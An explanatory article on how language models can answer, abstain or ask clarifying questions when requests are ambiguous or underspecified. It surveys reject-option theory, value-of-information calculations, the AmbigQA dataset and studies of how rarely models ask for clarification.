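# Clarification as a Third Action for Language Models: Asking for or Inferring Missing Context Before Answering or Abstaining

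## What it means to answer, abstain or ask

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user to get information that could change its response. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive many requests that leave something out, such as which of two films the user means, which country's law applies, or how long someone has held a job. The model can answer anyway, decline to answer, or ask. Engineers worked out the theory of answering and declining long before language models existed, and many systems and tests still allow only those two actions. One drawback of asking is that each question takes up the user's time.

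"Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", the running example in *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), is a request of this kind. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film, and the wording does not show which film the user means. If the model answers "Scarlett Johansson", users who meant the 1967 film get the wrong name. If it abstains, the user gets no name, even if the model knows both casts. If it asks which film the user means, a one-word reply is enough for it to answer correctly.

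A model answers when it commits to a response based on the information it has. It abstains when it declines to respond because it cannot give a reliable answer. It asks when it poses a clarifying question and postpones the choice between answering and abstaining until the user replies. A three-action policy is a rule for choosing among these actions. A system or test that allows only answering or abstaining has a two-action design.

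*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) distinguishes the actions by what information is missing. The system lists the facts that the request requires and checks which of them the request and any retrieved documents supply. It should answer if nothing is missing, ask if the user could supply what is missing, and abstain if no reply from the user could fill the gap. Baidya's example is a legal assistant that is asked, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The assistant finds the correct clause and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years of continuous service. The user has worked there for fourteen months. The reply is faithful to a genuine clause, but it misinforms the user because the assistant never established how long they had worked there.

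Abstention is different from refusal, though many writers use the words interchangeably (Baidya describes the correct abstention as an "honest refusal"). A model refuses when fulfilling the request would be harmful or against its rules, whether or not it knows the answer. For example, it may know how to make a poison but refuse to explain it. The model abstains on the snake question because it has no answer it can support, even though answering would be harmless. A count of "refusals" that includes both is hard to interpret, since a high number could mean that the model is cautious or that it often doesn't know the answer.

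### Three reasons for uncertainty

A model can lack a reliable answer for different reasons, and asking the user a question helps with only some of them. A request is ambiguous if it has several plausible readings that call for different responses, as in the snake example, where the user can say which film they meant. A request is underspecified if it has one plain reading but omits a fact or preference that a good response needs, as in the redundancy pay example, where the user can say how long they have worked for their employer. In other cases, the request is clear but the model doesn't know the answer. Asking the user who voiced the snake wouldn't help, because that is what they wanted to find out.

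The border between ambiguity and underspecification is not sharp, and one could also describe the snake question as omitting a year. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call both denotational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the question means. They distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is settled. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) draw nearly the same distinction, using the statistical term aleatoric uncertainty for the part that comes from ambiguity. The two kinds can occur together. A model may be unsure which film the user means and also not know who was in either cast, in which case the reply "the 1967 one" would not help it answer. Zhang and Choi conclude that a clarifying question is worth asking when the user's intent is unclear and the model has the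 knowledge to respond once it is clear.

That makes the right action depend on the model as well as on the request. Tang and colleagues separate world ambiguity, the number of correct answers to a request, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. The snake question has a world ambiguity of two for every model. Its model ambiguity is two for a model that can answer for both films, one for a model that can answer only for the remake, and zero for a model that can answer for neither. Under their rule, a model should abstain when its model ambiguity is zero, answer when it is one, and ask when it is two or more.

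In the middle case, a model that can answer only for the 2016 film will say "Scarlett Johansson" even to a user who means the cartoon. Under the rule, this is correct because the model has no other reading to act on. That seems fair if the model does not know that an earlier film exists, but it is less convincing if the model knows of the 1967 film and has never learned its cast. Such a model could say which film its answer covers, or ask which one the user means and abstain if it is the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer.

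Knowledge also affects how good a question can be. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity that is visible in the wording of a request from ambiguity that only knowledge reveals. Any reader can see that "Who won?" is incomplete, but can do little more than ask for more detail. The snake question looks complete, but someone who knows that there are two films can offer the user a choice between them. Requests like "Who won?" are also a problem for Baidya's scheme, which scores incompleteness as the missing share of all the facts involved. Under its formula, the model abstains when nearly everything is missing, even though the user could supply everything that "Who won?" lacks in half a sentence. The verbal definition is the better guide because it depends on whether the user can fill the gap.

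### Where the two-action design came from

The option to decline entered computing through machines that read print. In a 1957 paper, C. K. Chow of the business-machine company Burroughs analysed a device for reading numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques (reprinted in Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, but smudged ink or noise in the device could make a signal fit more than one character. Chow let the machine either identify the character or reject it. The designer assigned a penalty to every outcome (reading a four as an asterisk might be less serious than reading it as a nine), and the machine chose the decision with the lowest expected penalty.

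When all errors cost the same, the rule becomes very simple. As Chow set it out in a second paper in 1970, the machine computes the probability of each character given the signal, takes the largest, and rejects if that probability is below 1 − t. The threshold t comes from the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading:

$$t = \frac{W_{reject} - W_{correct}}{W_{error} - W_{correct}}$$

If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, the machine should reject every character for which its best guess is less than 90% likely to be right. Chow pointed out that rejection prevents errors but also discards some guesses that would have been correct.

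*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) supplied much of the current vocabulary for abstention. A selective classifier consists of one function that predicts a label and another that determines whether to release the prediction. Its coverage is the share of inputs for which it releases a prediction, and its risk is the average loss on those inputs. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 5%. A system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions, and researchers compare systems by the trade-off they achieve between risk and coverage. Language model researchers adopted this framework under the name selective prediction.

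*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and describes its common form as a function that takes an input and returns either a prediction or a special symbol for rejection. Neither output changes the input. That is a reasonable model for a cheque or a medical scan, because a cheque contains no information beyond what is written on it. But the formalism was always a little narrower than the practice around it, because it left out what happens after a rejection. Chow's rejected characters went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", and a rescan can produce a better input.

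One cause of rejection that Hendrickx and colleagues give is that the features a classifier receives may not determine which of two classes is correct. More training data will not help, because the deciding feature is missing. They call this "ambiguity rejection", although the inputs need not involve language. In the redundancy case, the missing feature is the user's length of service, which the user knows and can tell the model.

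### What a fixed input leaves out

To apply the reject option to language models, researchers usually compute a confidence score for each answer and have the model abstain when the score is below a threshold. Baidya objects that the score does not distinguish between two situations that need different treatment. In the first, nothing the system can consult covers the topic, and the honest response is to abstain. In the second, the system lacks a single fact that the user knows. If the system replies "I can't answer that" in both cases, the user in the second case does not learn that adding one sentence would have produced an answer.

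The score used in selective prediction is also a poor guide to when to ask. It estimates how likely the present answer is to be right, whereas the decision to ask requires, as Zhang and Choi put it, an estimate of how much the answer would improve after clarification. A model that knows nothing about either film, for example, has low confidence, but a reply would not improve its answer. A model that strongly associates the snake with Scarlett Johansson may be highly confident and still be wrong for a user who means the cartoon, an error that one question would have prevented. In experiments, Cole and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to their own answers help somewhat in detecting missing knowledge but cannot detect uncertainty about what the question means. A threshold on those probabilities therefore identifies few of the cases where asking would help most. Some tests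 make this worse by scoring a clarifying question as an abstention.

A model can also fill a gap without asking, by taking the missing information from earlier conversation or documents, or by guessing. Information filled in this way is inferred context, and people rely on it constantly. Zhang and Choi note that speakers leave out what a listener can work out from the time, the place and the company. "She's from Boston", for example, does not normally mean Boston, Georgia, and an assistant that asked which Boston was meant would be tiresome. The snake question also needs no clarification if the user has just mentioned taking the children to the 2016 film.

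Inferring missing context is a way to reach an answer, not a fourth action, but it matters a good deal whether the model discloses the inference. The replies "Scarlett Johansson" and "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" rely on the same guess, but only the longer one lets a user who meant the other film notice the mistake. When there is no sensible guess, a model can sometimes answer conditionally. The legal assistant couldn't have inferred how long the user had been employed, but it could have said that the user qualifies if they have two years' service. This works when one fact is missing and there are two possible outcomes, but with five missing facts the conditional answer becomes too long.

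### The AmbigQA dataset

Many of the experiments on asking and inferring use questions from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). The questions are real Google search queries that earlier researchers had answered from Wikipedia, assuming that each had a single answer. Min and colleagues paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these queries. When workers found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that each rewrite had exactly one correct answer. For "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" the dataset has one rewrite about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (4 November 2001) and another about the release in cinemas (16 November 2001).

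More than half of the questions in the development and test portions had several answers. In a sample of 100, the most common problem was an unclear reference to an event (39%), such as whether a television couple's wedding means the informal one or the legal one. Unclear properties appeared in 27% and unclear people or things in 23%, with some questions in more than one group. Much of this ambiguity becomes visible only after some reading, so a model or person who knows too little can miss it.

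Min and colleagues considered clarifying questions but chose to give the user all the answers at once, each with its rewritten question, rather than prolong the search. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) chose clarifying questions instead in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*. They added one to each of 5,653 ambiguous questions, using a language model to write the drafts and people to revise them where necessary. Researchers can use the resulting dataset to test whether a system detects the ambiguity, asks a good clarifying question and uses the reply.

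Zhang and Choi used AmbigQA to measure how much a user's reply to a clarifying question improves accuracy. They gave models an ambiguous question, a clarifying question and the user's response. Another model, which could see all the readings, had written the clarifying question and the response. With each reading weighted equally, GPT-3's share of correct answers rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they instead sampled readings using the original annotators' answers, it rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The higher starting point under sampling suggests that an unaided guess often matches the common reading, which favours inference. Asking still added ten points, but with near-ideal questions and replies.

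The dataset's weaknesses carry over into everything built on it. It lists readings without their likelihoods, so a far-fetched reading can count as much as the obvious one. Zhang and Choi judged that 44% of the ambiguities they examined in it had several valid answers, as in "When did west germany win the world cup?", where a list of years would serve most people better than the question "Which time?" The workers also missed some answers. Two of them working separately on the same question agreed only moderately, scoring 60.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus answers. Agreement was 89.0 when Min and colleagues compared their own answers with those of workers who had reviewed earlier attempts.

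Tang and colleagues found enough errors and omissions in AmbigQA that they compiled a corrected set of 100 questions, AmbigQA-HQ. They asked GPT-5.5 to list all plausible answers to each question in one go, then compared its list with the reference answers it could produce once the reading was spelled out. It scored 68.5 on the corrected set and 46.9 on 1,000 questions from the original. They attribute the gap mainly to faulty annotations, though the curated questions may also be easier. A model that scores badly on AmbigQA has sometimes found a reading that the annotators overlooked.

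## Theory: when asking is worth more than answering or abstaining

Decision theory, the study of choices with uncertain results, gives a standard method for deciding whether to ask. The designer scores each outcome by how good it is for the user and weights each score by the outcome's probability. The model then takes the action with the highest weighted average, or expected value. If the model can only answer or abstain, this rule sets a minimum confidence for answering. Adding the option to ask leads to a limit on how much a question can burden the user and still be worth asking.

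### The threshold for answering

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs k and abstaining is worth 0. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected value of answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If a wrong answer costs 2, the model should answer only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. This is Chow's rule for reading cheques in a different notation.

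Some recent tests of language models build the threshold into their scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes t the break-even point. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 3 points at 75%, though the paper misprints the second figure as 2, an error that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer from retrieved documents, sets the penalty at 4 points, which puts the threshold at 80%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

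*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such a rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its probability of being right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula for the loss from a wrong decision, which is (1 + k) times the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold, where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 2, a model that answers at 60% confidence loses 0.2 compared with abstaining, and one that answers at 20% loses 1.4. The models in that study kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a right answer.

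### Adding the option to ask

Suppose 60% of the people who ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* mean the 2016 film and 40% mean the 1967 film. Once the model knows which film the user means, it names the right actor 90% of the time. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −2 and abstaining 0.

If the model answers for the 2016 film, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, because the right name for one film is wrong for the other. The expected value is 0.54 − 2 × 0.46 = −0.38, so a model that can only answer or abstain should abstain, which is worth 0. If it asks which film the user means, its answer after the reply is worth 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. If c is the time and effort the question takes from the user, measured in the same units, asking is worth 0.7 − c. This is better than abstaining unless the time and effort of typing "the 2016 one" cancel out at least 70% of the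 right answer's value to the user.

The best action depends on the numbers. If the model is right only half the time even when it knows the film, an answer after the reply is worth 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. The model would then do best to abstain whatever the user replies, so it should abstain at once and spare the user the question. If instead one reading has a probability of 95% and the penalty for an error is only 0.2, answering at once is worth 0.826 and asking is worth 0.88 − c, so asking is better only if c is below 0.054.

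| Probabilities of the readings | Accuracy once the reading is known | Cost of an error | Answer now | Abstain | Ask | Asking is best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 90% | 2 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.70 − c | c < 0.70 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 50% | 2 | −1.10 | 0 | −c | never |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.448 | 0 | 0.88 − c | c < 0.432 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 90% | 2 | 0.565 | 0 | 0.70 − c | c < 0.135 |
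| 0.95 and 0.05 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.826 | 0 | 0.88 − c | c < 0.054 |

In the last three rows, the model would answer if it could not ask. The most that a question can be worth in such cases has a simple form. If r is the probability of the likelier reading, q the accuracy once the reading is known and k the cost of an error, it is

$$(1 - r) \times q \times (1 + k)$$

The value of asking a question is the chance of guessing the wrong reading, times the chance of answering correctly after the reply, times the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. Because these factors are multiplied, a question is worth little if any of them is small.

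Under the counting rule of Tang, Tomov and colleagues, a model that knows of both films but has learned the cast of only one should answer. With the original numbers, however, answering for the 2016 film is still worth −0.38. If the model asks, 60% of users name the film whose cast it knows and get an answer worth 0.7, and it abstains for the other 40%. Asking is therefore worth 0.42 − c, which makes it the best action as long as c is below 0.42.

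### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something, compared with deciding now. Decision theorists worked out the idea in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied it to language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user means θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if they do. The best that the model can expect without asking is

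$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

After a reply y to question q, the model revises its probabilities to b<sub>y</sub> and chooses again. The value of the question is the average over possible replies, minus the value of choosing now:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The model subtracts the cost c from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above 0. The rule covers all three choices when abstaining is one of the available actions. In the first snake example, the best immediate action is to abstain, so V(b) is 0. The value after either reply is 0.7, so the question is worth 0.7. The gain should not be measured from −0.38, the value of answering immediately, because a sensible model would have abstained.

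If asking carries no penalty, a truthful reply cannot make a well-calibrated model worse off on average, because the model can always ignore the reply and do what it had planned. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* for a model that updates its probabilities correctly and has the same actions available before and after the reply.

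For a similar reason, the best policy with three actions is never worse than the best policy with two, because it can choose never to ask. But the option to ask can make a poor policy worse. Suppose a model estimates that it will be right 90% of the time once the film is specified, but is actually right 50% of the time. With two actions, it abstains and scores 0. With three, it asks, then answers, and scores −0.5 − c on average. A model that asks about everything also loses points, but fewer. When c is 0.1, it loses 0.046 per request in the last row of the table.

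A reply that would not change the model's decision has no value as information, however much it reduces uncertainty. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate is willing to relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either reply can carry one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss, but only the first is likely to affect the hiring decision. A reply's value also depends on what the user wants the result for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family at breakfast. The type of wood in the table matters a good deal for a furniture catalogue but hardly at all otherwise.

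The formula needs two qualifications. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that can take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that the user's reply may give an assistant permission to act, which is valuable even if the assistant was already sure what the user wanted. They add that a question can be polite or help a working relationship, and those benefits fall outside the formula.

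### Averages and minorities

An expected value is an average over everyone who might send the same request. If 95% of people mean the 2016 film and the model answers without asking, the average can be high even though nearly all of the other 5% get the wrong name.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this problem with a simple model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but has some probability of differing from the group on each preference. The assistant may ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. The user gains one point for each preference the result satisfies and loses one point for each question.

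Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority and everyone shares their group's preferences. With three preferences, guessing the majority taste every time earns 2.7 points on average, while asking one question and inferring the rest earns 2. With 30 preferences, guessing earns 27 and asking one question earns 29, because the reply settles the 29 other choices. Individual variation makes a reply less informative, and Park and colleagues show that with enough variation it is best to ask no questions.

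When guessing is best on average in the three-preference case, minority users get nothing they want, so Park and colleagues also tested objectives that give extra weight to the users who fare worst. They used the sushi rankings of 5,000 people, counted each person's top two of ten types as liked, and subtracted 0.3 points for each question. Four questions gave the highest average score. The best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and to all ten with a still stronger one. But in their theoretical model, where each question subtracts as much as a satisfied preference adds, the best number eventually fell back to zero under extreme aversion to inequality, so more concern for minorities does not always justify more questions.

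### Estimating the value during a conversation

To use the formula, an assistant needs a list of things the user might mean and a value for each outcome. A real request comes with neither. REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, has a language model supply both as the conversation proceeds, without extra training. In their question-answering tests, it works as follows at each turn:

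1. The model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and five possible clarifying questions.
3. For each question, the model writes the reply that the user would give under each hypothesis. It revises the hypotheses after each imagined reply, drafts the answer it would then give, and grades that answer from 0 to 1. The average grade, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
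4. The model grades its present draft against the current hypotheses to get the value of answering now. If the user will be able to correct the answer, REVOIR adds the expected gain from a correction.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now, and otherwise answers.

The user sets the penalties through word budgets, for example 100 words per message to read and 50 to write. A message within its budget has no penalty, and the penalty rises to 1 at twice the budget. A short question therefore adds no penalty, however many the assistant has already asked, which is hard to reconcile with how annoying people find a fifth question. Grades never fall below 0, so a wrong answer is penalized no more than silence. This gives the assistant no reason to abstain, and the experiments test only the choice between asking and answering.

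The addition in step 4 matters because a correction also provides information. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and the model is always right once it knows the film. If it asks, every user has to reply, which takes effort c, and the result is worth 1 − c. If it answers for the 2016 film and the user can correct it with effort d, only the 40% who meant the other film have to do so, and the result is worth 1 − 0.4d on average. Answering first is therefore better when a correction takes as much effort as a reply, and asking is better only when a correction takes more than two and a half times as much.

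This argument assumes that the error does no harm before the user corrects it, which is false when an assistant has deleted the wrong files. It also assumes that the user notices the error.

### How the method performed

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA data, each with a specified intended meaning. A simulated user, which is a program given the missing information, answered the model's clarifying questions. In one condition the model's first answer was final, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. A second language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The information-gain variant chooses the questions that most reduce uncertainty, whether or not they would improve the answer. In ordinary prompting, the model reasons in words and decides for itself when to ask.

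| Method | Questions, first answer final | Grade | Questions + corrections, corrections allowed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information-gain variant, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

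The methods that ask questions differ little in grade. Even a model that rephrased the correct answer after seeing it scored only 0.619, so there was not much room for improvement. The benefit is clearer in user effort. On its smallest budget, REVOIR nearly matched the grade of ordinary prompting with about half as many questions. Allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's total demands on the user at larger budgets but increased those of the other methods. On the smallest budget, REVOIR's total also rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24.

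With the larger GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better answers than ordinary prompting, and the methods based on reducing uncertainty came close to REVOIR only by asking 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Setting the model to reason for longer did not help it decide when to ask. With ordinary prompting, it asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings.

In one result, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered immediately with some reasoning than when it used any method that let it ask questions. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The grader did not penalise length, so the model lost almost nothing by covering every reading. When a short list can cover the possible readings, asking is less valuable because answering immediately already works well. An assistant that can take an action only once cannot cover several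 readings this way.

The second test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for an earlier model trained to ask questions on this task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. That assistant received more replies, so REVOIR must have chosen better questions or made better use of the replies it got.

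All the users in these tests were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made some of them inattentive, with one reply in five being something like "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR largely kept its lead. They also had nine people read logged conversations in the role of the user and judge whether the final answer was satisfactory. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Several of these answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore send fewer corrections than simulated ones and end up with more wrong answers, which would make asking first more valuable than the tests suggest.

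### Horvitz's analysis of dialogue

The comparison of acting, asking and doing nothing is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

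Horvitz gave each action one value for when the user wants the service and another for when they do not. The expected value of acting is

$$p \times u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \times u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and the other two actions have formulas of the same form. On a graph against p, each is a straight line, and the program should choose whichever line is highest. Acting is the best choice when p is high and the worst when p is low. Asking is less good than acting when the user wants the service, but much less annoying when they do not, so its line is usually flatter and can be the highest in the middle of the range.

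Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not. In the same two cases, doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 0.8, respectively, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the program should do nothing when p is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer that the user wants one before opening it.

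Horvitz also looked for ways to make wrong guesses easy to recover from. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user take over. This reduces the need for questions in the same way that REVOIR's corrections do.

LookOut differs from the later methods in two ways. It offered help that the user had not requested, so doing nothing was less of a failure than abstaining from a direct question. Horvitz also assigned the value of dialogue directly, whereas the value-of-information formula derives it from what the system would do after each reply. This derivation matters when requests vary because, as Tang, Cao and colleagues show, a fixed threshold on one probability may no longer be best when the quality of the available actions or their risk also changes.

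### Can a model estimate these quantities?

One objection is that a model cannot observe how likely each reading is or how much a question annoys a particular user, who may be supervising several agents at once. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They found that the probabilities models assigned were reasonable in an animal-guessing game but less reliable for medical diagnoses.

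De Lima and Yang found that models also disagree about what is worth knowing. They gave 11 models short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for a stated purpose. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, all the models favoured pursuing an argument about multi-party politics for the topic it came from, but they diverged mainly on other topics. The study did not specify what decision the information would inform, so it is weaker evidence about requests with a clear task. Still, it suggests that two assistants using the same formula could ask very different questions.

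The decision often tolerates large errors in the probability estimates. In the snake example, with c at 0.1 and a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, asking is the best action whenever the likelier reading has a probability below about 96%, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 60% or 80%. Estimates matter more near the break-even point, but choosing the wrong action there does little harm. The dangerous errors are large ones, such as estimating that the model is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 50%. It is also dangerous if the model misses a reading entirely, because no question about that reading will appear to have any value.

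Users and designers can also set some of the values. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or choose the two thresholds for asking and acting. Horvitz observed that a threshold chosen directly still implies a view of the downsides. The designer of a system that never asks has likewise assumed, in effect, that the downside of every question outweighs its possible benefit. Designers therefore can't justify leaving questions out just because the downside of asking is hard to estimate.

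Whether rough estimates are good enough is partly an empirical question. Dong and colleagues compared their method with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until confidence reached a threshold. They tuned the alternatives for each task and per-question penalty but did not tune their own method, which still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty was high. In a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 scored by a model that asked nothing, because its questions lost more in penalties than they gained.

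The calculation also looks only one question ahead. Asking which country the user lives in may not improve the answer by itself, but it may show which question to ask next. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this as a limitation of REVOIR. Instead of calculating each question's value, Pranav M R and colleagues train a model on whole conversations with simulated users of varying patience, rewarding it for the missing details it recovers. In a study with 76 people who used the trained assistant to reproduce reference images, it produced closer matches than the untrained model, with fewer questions and in less time.

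## Tests on single questions: how often models ask unprompted

In a simple test of how often models ask for missing context, researchers send incomplete requests one at a time and classify each first reply. Nobody has to answer the model's questions, so researchers can run the test on thousands of requests. Most results suggest that models ask too rarely, though the size of the shortfall depends on how obvious the missing information is and on what the researchers count as a question.

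### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 labelled ambiguous by its annotators and 425 unambiguous. In the first test, the models had to answer each question, and GPT-5 nano judged whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or more than one of these. In the second test, the models read a definition of ambiguity and had to say whether each question met it. The table shows the results without retrieved passages. Adding passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

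| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Unambiguous questions recognised | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
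| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when they had to judge them. When they had to answer them, they typically did so in more than 95% of replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more for unambiguous questions than for ambiguous ones, so it was not responding to ambiguity. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked noticeably more about ambiguous questions, and that amounts to about 13 questions out of 575. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answering more than asking.

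Their title says that the models know, which overstates the results. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the unambiguous ones. About 64% of the questions it flagged were therefore ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of the whole sample, so its labels were not very informative. It also flagged 65% of the questions that had been rewritten to have a single reading. GPT-4 called almost everything unambiguous. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on unambiguous ones ranged from 51% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. Some of the apparent mistakes are probably the annotators', since AmbigQA misses some readings. But the models could also label a question correctly for the wrong reason. They attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. An example of unclear scope is "Where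 did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent or a single battle.

The models may sometimes have failed to ask because they knew only one of the answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues found that even the strongest model they tested could supply far fewer answers to AmbigQA questions than the dataset lists. However, GPT-4o correctly answered every rewritten version of about 116 of the 575 ambiguous questions, so it knew all the listed answers to those, and it still asked for clarification on only three of them.

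The difference between the two prompts probably matters more, because an instruction to judge ambiguity leads the model to look for a second reading, whereas an instruction to answer does not. Better evidence that models notice missing information and answer anyway comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, compared those steps with the final replies to questions that lacked a necessary fact. Even after training on such questions, a Qwen3 model noticed the problem in 77.8% of cases but withheld an answer in only 63.6%. The recognition and the answer occur in the same response, so a difference in prompts cannot explain the gap between these figures.

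Small differences in the asking rates are unreliable because the judge's labels are inconsistent. The judge marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, and almost none as containing a question or refusal, yet it classified only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. That inconsistency of about seven points is larger than any asking rate in the table. A reply that named both actors in the snake example would also count as a plain answer, so an answer rate of 95% does not mean that the model silently guessed 95% of the time.

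### Results on newer models

These models are old by late 2026. The newest OpenAI model among them, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. The Claude models are version 3.5 in the paper's text, though one of its tables lists version 4.5. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA without any hint that the questions were ambiguous. They ran a separate conversation for each reading a user might have in mind, so 1,142 questions became 3,649 conversations. A simulated user corrected wrong assumptions.

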